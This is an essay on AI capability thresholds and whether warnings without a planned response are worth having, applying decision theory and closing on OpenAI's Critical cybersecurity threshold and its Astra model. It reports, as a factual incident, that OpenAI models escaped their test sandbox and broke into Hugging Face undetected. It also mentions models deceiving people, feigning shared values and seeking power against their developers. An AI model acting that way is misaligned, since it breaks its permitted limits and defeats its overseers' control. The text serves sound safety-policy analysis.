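# AI danger thresholds with no planned response: are the warnings worth having?

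## Capability thresholds and the response they are meant to trigger

Companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models run capability evaluations, which test for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe. An evaluation might measure how well a model guides a beginner through laboratory work relevant to biological weapons, or how reliably it breaks into a computer network. For the most worrying abilities, the companies decide in advance what level of ability would require stronger safeguards. These levels are called capability thresholds, or tripwires. An alarm is a finding that a model has crossed a threshold, or that its developer can no longer rule out that it has.

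Developers publish their thresholds and safeguards in safety frameworks. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

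A developer can use such a document to define exactly when to worry while saying almost nothing about what it will do then. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Even the more detailed frameworks give less detail about their highest levels, where the danger is greatest. OpenAI describes the security it requires for models at its "High" level but not for those at "Critical", the level above. The Emirati company G42 spells out safeguards against misuse for its first three levels but not for its fourth. A comparison in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic's levels from the fourth upward as "not yet defined". Stelling and colleagues scored the documents rather than the companies' conduct, and companies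 may have plans they have not published.

The value of a warning with no planned response depends a good deal on what the warning consists of and why there is no plan.

### If-then commitments

Developers usually link thresholds to safeguards through if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to put them in place. Holden Karnofsky set out this form at length in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute where he was a visiting scholar. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), published that December, proposed six abilities that could serve as X. Karnofsky credits the term "if-then commitment" to another paper, and *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) had already called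 on companies to make "if-then" commitments. He is not a neutral party, since he helped METR develop the idea in 2023, is married to Anthropic's president, as he discloses, and joined the company in January 2025.

The primer works through the example of chemical and biological weapons in detail. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still have both the expertise and the desire to use it. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would remove that protection. Karnofsky therefore places the tripwire at the ability to advise a malicious person who has a college education, no specialist training, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model crosses it if its advice would give such a person a substantial chance (he suggests above 10 percent) of producing and releasing a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

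Beyond that point he calls for two safeguards. The developer may deploy the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get the advice from it. It may store the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model, only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Both safeguards are necessary because a thief with the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot provide these safeguards should not deploy the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing development once the tripwire is near.

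Both safeguards, though, are outcomes rather than methods. The methods Karnofsky lists include training the model to refuse, monitoring what users ask, and removing dangerous knowledge from the model. A "red team" of testers would then try to defeat them. But when he wrote, getting models to refuse reliably was an unsolved problem, and he saw no guarantee that anyone would solve it on any particular schedule. So even the best-developed example sets a standard for the response but leaves much of the response to be invented.

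He thought that was useful anyway, because it gives the people who design evaluations a definite target. A company that expects to reach the tripwire by a certain year can plan backwards from that date and hire people to build the safeguards it will need. People who disagree about when the danger will arrive can also accept the same commitment, because those who think it never will are agreeing to little more than some testing.

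### What sets off an alarm

The ideal test for the weapons tripwire would be to give amateurs the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make the weapon, and compare their results with those of a group without the model. Nobody can run that test, but researchers can approximate it by using a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, though this takes considerable money and time. In 2024 developers mostly used much cheaper tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry.

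A model that does badly on simple tests, such as questions about virology, is unlikely to be able to coach an amateur through making a virus. A high score removes this evidence of safety but does not show that the model is dangerous. Companies are describing this situation when they announce that they "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold. Confirming that it has requires much stronger evidence, such as amateurs completing a safe task as hard as the dangerous one with the model's help.

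According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that they had seen early warnings or could not rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold, and they added safeguards as a precaution. Such doubt can last for months. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls the range in which neither case can be made a "grey zone" and thinks it may be vast.

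More testing reduces the uncertainty but does not eliminate it. Bengio and colleagues point out that evaluations can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails a test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training. They recommend large safety margins. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, which requires safeguards once tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire, before anyone has shown that it has reached it.

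His second paper adds the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. Once a model passes it, there is no practical way to show that the model lacks the ability, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer without establishing whether the model is dangerous, and a threshold may be unable to do more.

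Several of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) doubted that a developer could escape this difficulty by defining the threshold more exactly. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. A benchmark score, for example, is easy to check but is only a proxy for the harm people fear.

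### How often an alarm is right

Medicine and statistics have standard measures for the quality of an alarm. *Sensitivity* is the share of real dangers that set it off. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that set it off. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that point to a real danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers test 1,000 models, 20 of which have the dangerous ability, using a test with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent.

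| | Ability present | Ability absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm fires | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The test catches 18 of the 20 dangerous models, which sounds good. But 98 of its 116 alarms are false, so its positive predictive value is only about 16 percent. The cause is the rarity of the danger. Writing $s$ for sensitivity, $f$ for the false-positive rate and $p$ for the share of models that are dangerous,

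$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

If 200 of the 1,000 models were dangerous instead of 20, the same test would have a positive predictive value of 69 percent.

If the developers add a buffer so that the alarm fires earlier, it might catch all 20 dangerous models but also go off for 30 percent of the harmless ones. They would then have 314 alarms, about 6 percent of them real. OpenAI's framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, aims for evaluations with "high precision and high recall", which are other names for positive predictive value and sensitivity. Moving the trigger point usually raises one and lowers the other, and improving both requires a better test.

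Nobody can fill in the table for AI models, because there are few frontier models and no independent record of which ones were dangerous. If a developer adds safeguards and nothing bad happens, nobody learns whether the alarm was false or the safeguards worked. Any positive predictive value quoted for an AI alarm therefore depends on a guess at $p$.

### The thinner half of the commitment

Karnofsky proposes five criteria for a good tripwire. It should correspond to a plausible threat. The potential damage should be enormous, with a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. The description should be concrete enough to guide a limit eval. The ability it describes should be one that might appear fairly soon. Finally, the safeguards should be hard to put in place, because a developer could adopt quick and cheap ones now and would need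 no tripwire.

That last criterion selects the dangers for which a response is least likely to be ready. A threshold with no finished response is therefore close to normal under these criteria and isn't a drafting mistake.

His six candidates support this. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for amateurs and one for state programmes. He can name safeguards for both, although they need to be stronger against states. For the two that concern cyberattacks, he suggests intensively assessing whether the model helps attackers more than defenders before deploying it widely, which is further study rather than a safeguard. For a model that makes political persuasion much cheaper, he proposes a closer review and allows that the best policy might be to let everyone use it. The sixth is AI that automates AI research. For this he wants security against the strongest spy agencies, a framework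 for international coordination, and a plan for preventing or detecting "rogue" models that seek power against their developers' wishes. He writes that it is unclear how or when anyone will be able to prevent or detect such models reliably.

Karnofsky concedes that the science is young, and that evaluations and safeguards that look sensible today may look ill-conceived within a year or two. He also concedes that testers will probably never fully rule out a tripwire capability, and that the approach, though suited to discrete, preventable catastrophes, works poorly for harms that build up from many small incidents. Above all, he does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, so in the long run the scheme needs regulation and probably international agreement. Until then, a careful company might hold back while a careless one rushes ahead,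 so he suggests "escape clauses" that release a developer from its commitments if a rival outside the scheme is close to building more capable models.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that mature risk management could take decades, so companies should publish unfinished commitments and treat their frameworks as they treat their software, releasing early and revising often. This is a persuasive argument against waiting for perfection, but it assumes that companies will fill in the response before a model reaches the threshold.

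### Four ways a response can be missing

"No planned response" covers several different situations, and they call for different remedies.

A response is *unknown* when nobody knows what would work. Control of rogue AI is the clearest example. Stelling and colleagues found it the weakest area of the safeguards they scored, with a median of 6 percent, and when they looked for countermeasures, they mostly found research directions. Neither spending nor a company decision can close this gap until someone discovers what works.

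A response is *unspecified* when options exist but nobody has chosen among them. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed security and deployment measures but, as Karnofsky noted in his Carnegie Endowment primer, did not match them to its capability levels. The company would decide case by case. Leaving the choice open lets a company learn more before deciding, but it also means deciding after the warning, when a finished model is ready for release.

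A response is *infeasible* when it is known but whoever hears the alarm cannot carry it out. Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves may be an example. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing that protection within about two years. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he saw no plausible way to get it in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The same alarm might be more useful to someone with greater means, such as a government.

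Finally, a response is *not credible* when somebody has chosen it but nobody is bound, funded or willing to carry it out. Most companies hedge their promises to pause with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Anthropic dropped its own pause commitment in February 2026, and Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they had already thought a pause unlikely. They also report Anthropic's argument that the burdensome consequences of declaring a threshold crossed had given it an incentive not to do so. If that is right, a response that nobody wants to carry out also makes the warning less reliable, because it gives companies a reason not to admit that a threshold has been crossed.

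In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replied that he had always placed his hopes in regulation, not voluntary pauses. The critic seems right that such a promise guarantees nothing. But Karnofsky's point is about what else it might achieve, and even a non-binding promise can give legislators a model to copy.

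A default pause appears to address several of these gaps at once. The developer stops when a warning is triggered and does not resume until someone has worked out a response. OpenAI's rule for its Critical level has roughly this form. A developer can stop without knowing which safeguards will work, so the rule covers cases where the response is unknown or unspecified. But a pause is also among the most expensive things a company can promise, so the promise would probably not be credible.

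The cases that follow come from AI companies, hospitals, famine relief, conservation and law. Each shows at least one of these four kinds of gap.

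## When a warning without a planned response is worth having

In 1966 the American decision theorist Ronald Howard described a way to measure the value of information by how much it improves the average outcome of someone's decisions. Information that could not change any decision is therefore worth nothing to the person deciding, however accurate or frightening it is. For example, someone who carries an umbrella every day gains nothing from a weather forecast. According to the textbook chapter *The Value of Information and Control*, information never has negative value, because a decision-maker can always ignore it. Both results assume that the decision-maker reasons correctly and has no rivals watching. Several difficulties with AI alarms arise because those assumptions fail.

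Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, apply the rule to companies that test AI systems already in use, such as a system that interviews job candidates. In their mathematical model, testing has no value if the company cannot make repairs or has fixed its repair schedule in advance. They conclude that nobody can judge a testing budget separately from a repair budget. Testing is also worthless if repairs are free and the company can make all of them, because it will repair everything whatever the tests show. Testing is useful between these extremes, for example when a company suspects two faults, can fix only one, and needs to learn which is worse.

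### Why doctors ask for a treatment first

Medicine has a similar rule, partly for ethical reasons. Wilson and Jungner (1968), in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, a handbook for the World Health Organization, listed ten conditions for screening people who feel well. They called the ability to treat the disease "perhaps the most important". Three of their conditions match reasons an AI threshold may lack a workable response: there should be an accepted treatment (otherwise the response is unknown), facilities to provide it (otherwise it is infeasible) and an agreed policy on whom to treat (otherwise it is unspecified).

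Wilson and Jungner's objection to screening without a treatment goes further than Howard's. A useless test wastes money, but a doctor who alerts a patient to a condition that early treatment does not improve may do harm. In their example, lung cancer, chest X-rays could find tumours before patients had symptoms, yet at least one survey found that these patients survived little if any longer than those who came to a doctor later. Wilson and Jungner doubted that mass screening for lung cancer was useful, and thought it better to teach the public about smoking.

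They did not apply these conditions to surveys, which use the same tests to learn how common a disease is and how it develops. They wanted surveys and trials to come before screening. Once most doctors believe that early treatment works, they warned, withholding it from a comparison group seems unethical, and the belief passes into "the realm of folklore".

Many capability evaluations resemble surveys in this sense. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models such testing as a way to estimate a lower bound on what the most advanced systems can do, so that people are less likely to be unprepared. A test with no planned response can show how fast an ability is growing and where safeguards are most urgent. Under Howard's rule, the results still have to change someone's decision, but it may be a funder's or a regulator's, and it may be about a later model. A survey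 doesn't need a tripwire, though, and a company that sets one is claiming that the result will affect what it does with the model it has just tested.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model does 100 units of harm unless somebody prevents it. The developer can prevent the harm by pausing, but the pause causes a loss of 20 units. The developer also has an alarm that goes off for 90 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of safe ones.

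Without the alarm, the developer should carry on, because the expected loss from carrying on is 0.1 × 100 = 10, while the loss from pausing is 20. With the alarm, the developer should pause if it fires and carry on if it does not.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, alarm fires | 0.09 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Harmless, alarm fires | 0.18 | 20 | 3.6 |
| Dangerous, no alarm | 0.01 | 100 | 1.0 |
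| Harmless, no alarm | 0.72 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 6.4 |

The alarm lowers the expected loss from 10 to 6.4, so it is worth 3.6, even though two of every three alarms are false. After an alarm, the chance of danger is 0.09 / 0.27, or one in three, so continuing has an expected loss of 33.3, which is more than the loss from pausing. A perfect alarm would be worth 8, because the developer would then pause only for the 10 percent of models that are dangerous.

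The university lecture *Value of Imperfect Information* gives the general method, which in terms of losses is

$$V = \min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a)] - \sum_z P(z)\,\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a)\mid z],$$

where $a$ is an action, $L(a)$ the loss that follows from it, and $z$ a possible signal, here "alarm" or "no alarm". The first term is the expected loss from the best action chosen without the signal. The second is the average loss when the decision-maker picks the best action after each signal.

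If no response works, the expected loss is 10 with or without the alarm, so the alarm is worth 0. It is also worth 0 if a response exists but causes too large a loss itself. If pausing causes a loss above 33.3, the developer should not pause even after an alarm. If that loss is below about 1.4, the developer should pause even when the alarm is silent, because there is still a 1.4 percent chance of danger. The alarm is worth most, 6.3, when pausing causes a loss of exactly 10, because a developer without an alarm would then have no reason to prefer pausing or continuing. According to the lecture, forecasts are likewise most valuable to people close to the boundary between two decisions.

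### Looking for a remedy after the alarm

Now suppose that the developer can't pause and nobody knows a remedy. The developer can search for one at a cost of 5, and with probability $q$ it finds a remedy that averts the harm.

After an alarm, the expected harm is 33.3, so a search saves 33.3$q$ on average and is worth its cost if $q$ exceeds 0.15. Without an alarm, the expected harm is 10, and a search is worthwhile only if $q$ exceeds 0.5. If $q$ is between 0.15 and 0.5, the developer should search only if the alarm fires. The alarm changes the decision, so it has value even though nobody had a response ready.

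| Chance that the search succeeds | Expected loss without the alarm | Expected loss with the alarm | Value of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 10.00 | 8.65 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 10.00 | 6.85 | 3.15 |
| 0.8 | 7.00 | 4.15 | 2.85 |
| 1.0 | 5.00 | 2.35 | 2.65 |

At $q$ = 0.3 the alarm is worth 1.35, a bit more than a third of its value with a reliable pause. At $q$ = 0.1 it is worth nothing, because the search is not worthwhile even after an alarm.

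The bottom half of the table is less intuitive. Once $q$ passes 0.5, the developer should look for a remedy with or without an alarm, and the alarm is mainly useful for avoiding unnecessary searches. At this search cost, anyone who thinks safeguards are more likely than not to be found therefore has no good reason to wait for a warning before looking. Waiting makes sense only for remedies that are too unlikely to be found to justify a search at a 10 percent chance of danger, but likely enough to justify one at 33 percent.

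All of this assumes that the search ends before the harm occurs. If it finishes in time only with probability $t$, the value of the alarm at $q$ = 0.3 falls from 1.35 to 2.7$t$ − 1.35. Even an accurate alarm is therefore worth nothing here if half of the searches finish too late. Wilson and Jungner's fourth condition likewise requires a disease to have an early stage that doctors can recognise and that lasts long enough to be useful.

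The test results that prompted a search for safeguards may also go out of date if the search is long. Zhang and Esposito tracked an AI interviewer whose performance changed even between logged software updates. They estimated that after about five weeks, uncertainty about its reliability had grown as large as the biggest difference they observed after an update. The estimate is imprecise and concerns only one product, but a developer that spends a year looking for safeguards would probably have to test again before using them.

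### Ignored alarms, false comfort and rivals

In the example, two in three alarms are false, and staff who get many false alarms may stop responding to them, a problem known in hospitals as alarm fatigue. If the developer ignores half of its alarms, the alarm loses half of its value, so with the pause it is worth 1.8 instead of 3.6. If testing costs 1 per model, an alarm backed by a reliable pause remains worthwhile until the developer ignores about 72 percent of warnings, while one backed only by a search at $q$ = 0.3 stops being worthwhile at 26 percent. An organisation with no ready response therefore has to act on a larger share of its alarms to make testing worthwhile.

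An alarm that stays silent can also make people careless. Wilson and Jungner reported a worry among American public health writers that mass screening might spread "a false sense of security". In the example, the chance of danger when the alarm is silent is 1.4 percent. If the developer takes silence as proof of safety and drops other precautions, that chance rises. A rise to about 6.3 percent cancels everything gained from the alarm and the pause. If the alarm leads only to a search, a rise to 3.2 percent cancels the gain. The textbook rule that information never hurts does not apply here because the developer misreads the information.

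A pause by one company averts little harm if a rival builds the same model anyway. In the example, a pause must avert at least 60 percent of the expected harm to be worthwhile. Announcing an alarm could also reveal to competitors that a powerful ability is within reach. If that raised the chance of a catastrophe elsewhere by more than 13 percentage points, the alarm would do more harm than good even with a reliable pause. If the search were the only response, a 5-point increase would be enough.

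Game theorists disagree about how rivals would behave. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe hurts all the competitors equally. A company that waits still suffers if its rival causes the disaster, so the harm counts equally against racing and waiting, and making the disaster worse does not slow anyone down. Tan concludes that warning shots, meaning disasters too small to end civilisation, would not deter the competitors either, because the prize for winning would be unchanged. He proposes making developers legally liable for harm and sharing the prize.

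*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has a more hopeful result. It followed a public call in September 2026 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the frontier of AI so that safety work could catch up. In its model, two firms choose their speed at every moment while a safety threshold rises steadily as research and institutions improve. When the firms are level, both pause if they are only slightly past the threshold and both race if they are far past it. The two models differ on whether a firm that holds back can expect its rival to do the same. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given once a race is under way. If the more hopeful model is right, an early warning is worth much more than a late one, which might come only after both firms are no longer willing to pause.

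### Promises that become tempting to break

A developer that promises a response in advance may still face these problems. The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) explain in *Rules Rather than Discretion* why such a promise can fail even if everyone involved is well-meaning and well-informed.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government could announce that it will never build dams to protect the area, and if people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But once there are houses, it is best to protect them. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Each decision is sensible at the time, but the outcome is worse than if the government had been able to bind itself.

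Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Let $x_1$ be what people do before the flood, $x_2$ what they do afterwards, $\pi_2$ the government's later policy and $S$ the welfare of society. A government that chooses its policy when the time comes will satisfy

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}=0.$$

The best plan made in advance has an extra term on the left-hand side,

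$$\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right],$$

which is the effect that the expected policy has on people's earlier behaviour. By the time the government acts, that behaviour is in the past, so the term drops out of its reasoning.

The same thing can happen to a promise to pause. Suppose that pausing means a loss of 35 instead of 20. Pausing is then not worthwhile even after an alarm, because the expected harm from carrying on is only 33.3. Suppose the company promises to pause anyway, and its engineers, who would hate a pause, build safeguards early and cut the chance of danger from 10 percent to 5. Leaving aside the effort of building them, the expected loss with the promise is 8.7, which is better than 10. But if the alarm then fires, the safeguards are already in place and the chance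 of danger is only 19 percent. Carrying on has an expected loss of 19 and pausing has a loss of 35, so the company has a strong reason to break its promise. If the engineers expect it to do so, they never build the safeguards, and the expected loss goes back to 10.

In *Rules vs. Discretion*, the St. Louis Fed, a branch of the American central bank, explains the theory that the public learns to discount such promises unless a binding rule stops policymakers from breaking them. By that standard, most safety frameworks are weak. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers on whether they had a policy to halt development until safeguards were good enough. None scored above 50 percent, and eight scored 25 percent or less. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves the decision until the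 pressure to continue is greatest.

### What a fire alarm does

The alarms discussed so far are useful only because they change someone's estimate of the danger. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues that real fire alarms mostly work in another way. He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. In other versions, students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, while students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent of the time.

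His explanation is that people look to others before deciding whether something is an emergency, and that everyone tries to look calm while doing so. He notes that smoke seeping under a door is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

In the example, suppose a company's researchers find evidence that raises the chance of danger to one in three. If the company pauses only 10 percent of the time when the evidence circulates quietly, the warning is worth 0.36. If a public alarm based on the same evidence raises that to 75 percent, the warning is worth 2.7. These percentages come from a study of students in a smoky room and are no guide to how companies behave, but they show that an alarm can be worth several times more without being any more accurate. Common knowledge might also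 make new responses possible, such as several rivals pausing together. But making people quicker to act does not help if nothing they can do will work.

Yudkowsky himself expects no such alarm for artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that matches people in all areas. He thinks every sign of it will be arguable until it exists. Capability thresholds are an attempt to provide an alarm, because companies agree beforehand on what will count as a sign. But a developer's announcement that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability is still ambiguous, much more like smoke under a door than a fire alarm.

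Yudkowsky also gives reasons to doubt that people without a planned response will find one later. If aliens were due to land in thirty years, he writes, a serious person who proposed to do nothing yet would have a schedule of what to do and when, and someone without a schedule would just be procrastinating. He also proposes a "law of continued failure", that institutions that handle a problem badly before a warning tend to handle it badly afterwards. The worked example assumes that people are equally likely to ignore an alarm whether or not they have planned for it. If Yudkowsky is right, the lack of a planned response is itself a sign that nobody will ever look for one. One reader of the essay similarly commented that people leave when they hear a fire alarm because they have practised it since childhood.

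### Whether warning shots change anything

A near miss or a small disaster might get people's attention where test results do not. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts this in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). He treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a trial run. In early 2021 he advised people worried about AI to push for better government policy on biological risks, above all a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. He argued that if governments would not restrict a small, poorly funded field after a pandemic had killed millions, they would certainly not restrain AI, which has enormous commercial backing. By 2022, he wrote, the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing".

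One commenter pointed to other cases: the strong American reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the work to prevent computer failures in the year 2000 and the programme to track asteroids. The commenter argued that the response depends on things such as whether the threat is sudden, who advises the government and whether options for acting already exist. Another had worked on pandemic policy in Britain and found it surprisingly easy to influence. A defender of Soares replied that AI is harder than any of these problems, so governments would have to do much better than they ever have.

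COVID-19 is also an imperfect test, because nobody has established that gain-of-function research caused the pandemic. Governments could take the warning seriously and still disagree about that response. Even if Soares is right about governments, his argument only reduces the value of an alarm. With just a 10 percent chance that anyone acts, an alarm backed by a reliable pause is still worth 0.36, which could justify a cheap test but not an expensive one. His argument also concerns governments more than companies, in which he places somewhat more hope.

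*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes how the release of ChatGPT convinced its writer that AI of greater than human ability would arrive within their lifetime. The writer credits years of earlier thinking about what such an event would mean, and says that "most of the action happened beforehand in my head". Others saw the same event and didn't reach that conclusion. On this account, a warning shot works on people who have decided in advance what they would take it to mean. Setting a capability threshold can be a way to decide this, even when its author has no safeguards to offer.

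### Pausing before anyone knows the remedy

Some contributors to the online forum LessWrong argue that a developer should pause by default when it notices a danger, because stopping gives it more time to find adequate protection than carrying on. They would still like the developer to write a tentative plan in advance.

How well this works depends on what the pause achieves. In the first version of the example, the pause averted the harm outright. A temporary pause only holds the danger back while people look for a remedy. If the pause costs 20 and the search costs 5, pausing and searching is worthwhile after an alarm only if the search has at least a 75 percent chance of success. If the pause costs 5, a 30 percent chance is enough. An open-ended pause holds the danger back for as long as it lasts, but its cost keeps growing, and a developer that expects the total to exceed 33.3 would do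 better to take the risk. Short, low-cost pauses are therefore much easier to justify than a promise to stop for as long as it takes.

Timing also limits the options. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that wants to keep risk below a fixed ceiling and finish before its lead over competitors runs out. A useful pause has to begin before the risk exceeds the ceiling, last long enough for safety research to protect the work that follows, and end before the lead runs out. Sometimes no pause meets all three conditions. In one scenario, a developer that returns to its usual safety spending after the pause would need to pause for more than 12 months.

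The most ambitious version of the LessWrong argument is that developers should adopt retroactive if-then commitments, acting as if they had written them several years ago and honouring them now. According to this argument, a careful person in 2020 would probably have promised to pause if AI models deceived people or pretended to share their developers' values. Models have since done these things or come close. Nobody knows the right safeguards, so companies should pause until safety researchers agree on which ones are necessary and the companies have put them in place.

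This idea is attractive because it counters the habit of explaining away each warning once it arrives. Its supporters add that a developer should stop when a model looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof. The worked example supports them on this point, since a one-in-three chance of danger was enough to justify a pause. But the people drawing up the imagined promises already know which lines models have crossed, and could easily choose those lines. They may also have learned since 2020 that some of the behaviour they feared is common in models that do little harm. In the example, a pause that loses the developer 20 is worthwhile only while the false-positive rate stays below 0.4. If experience showed that the old tripwire went off for half of all harmless models, the chance of danger after an alarm would be one in six, and a developer that kept its promise would lose 20 to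 avoid an expected loss of 16.7.

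## OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold and the Astra model

OpenAI adopted a default pause more than a year before it had a model that could trigger one. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. The framework deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing kind of threat significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A Critical model creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

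A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. One is to find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many important, well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The other is to take a broad goal, devise a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target, and carry out the attack from start to finish. OpenAI feared that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own.

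A model reaches the Critical threshold for biology if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new pathogen in the most serious class. It also reaches the threshold if it could complete the whole process of making a biological threat by itself once connected to laboratory equipment.

An appendix to the framework gives detailed examples of safeguards for High models. For Critical models, the main instruction is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not write that standard. It said it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one.

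The earlier version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), set a higher bar for the first cybersecurity route, which required attacks "across all software projects". The second route was the same. The response was different, and it did include a condition for resuming work. OpenAI would test a dangerous model again with its safeguards switched on, and could develop it further only if its risk score fell to High or below, and release it only if the score fell to Medium or below.

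This condition was weak, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explained in April 2025. A model that usually refuses dangerous requests will do well on such a test, but a determined user may still trick it. The post described the new framework as clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but noted that its responses to Critical models were "not yet specified". It also criticised the requirement that safeguards for High models "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, because that phrase could describe adequate safeguards at any level of danger and so did not specify how good they had to be.

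The 2023 version had also promised forecasts of future risks, to give OpenAI time to prepare safeguards. According to the same post, the 2025 version hardly mentioned forecasting. OpenAI thus had a public reminder of the missing part of its plan almost sixteen months before it needed that part.

### From the Hugging Face break-in to the release of Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, during testing. They had broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts. The test measured the models' hacking ability, and its procedure included turning off the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development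 After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing The Verge, adds that OpenAI did not catch the intrusion when it happened.

OpenAI responded by stopping its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let work resume case by case. In the first week of August, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

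At the end of that week, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet a new set of security controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent (a system that takes actions through software tools) and planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

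On 18 August OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work that did not yet meet the new security rules.

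OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and said that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first alarm, but kept access to its most advanced cybersecurity features restricted.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety concerns. Its main rival, Anthropic, did not follow, and told reporters that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Axios wrote that both companies were slowing some releases, "but neither is stopping".

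### How strong the evidence was

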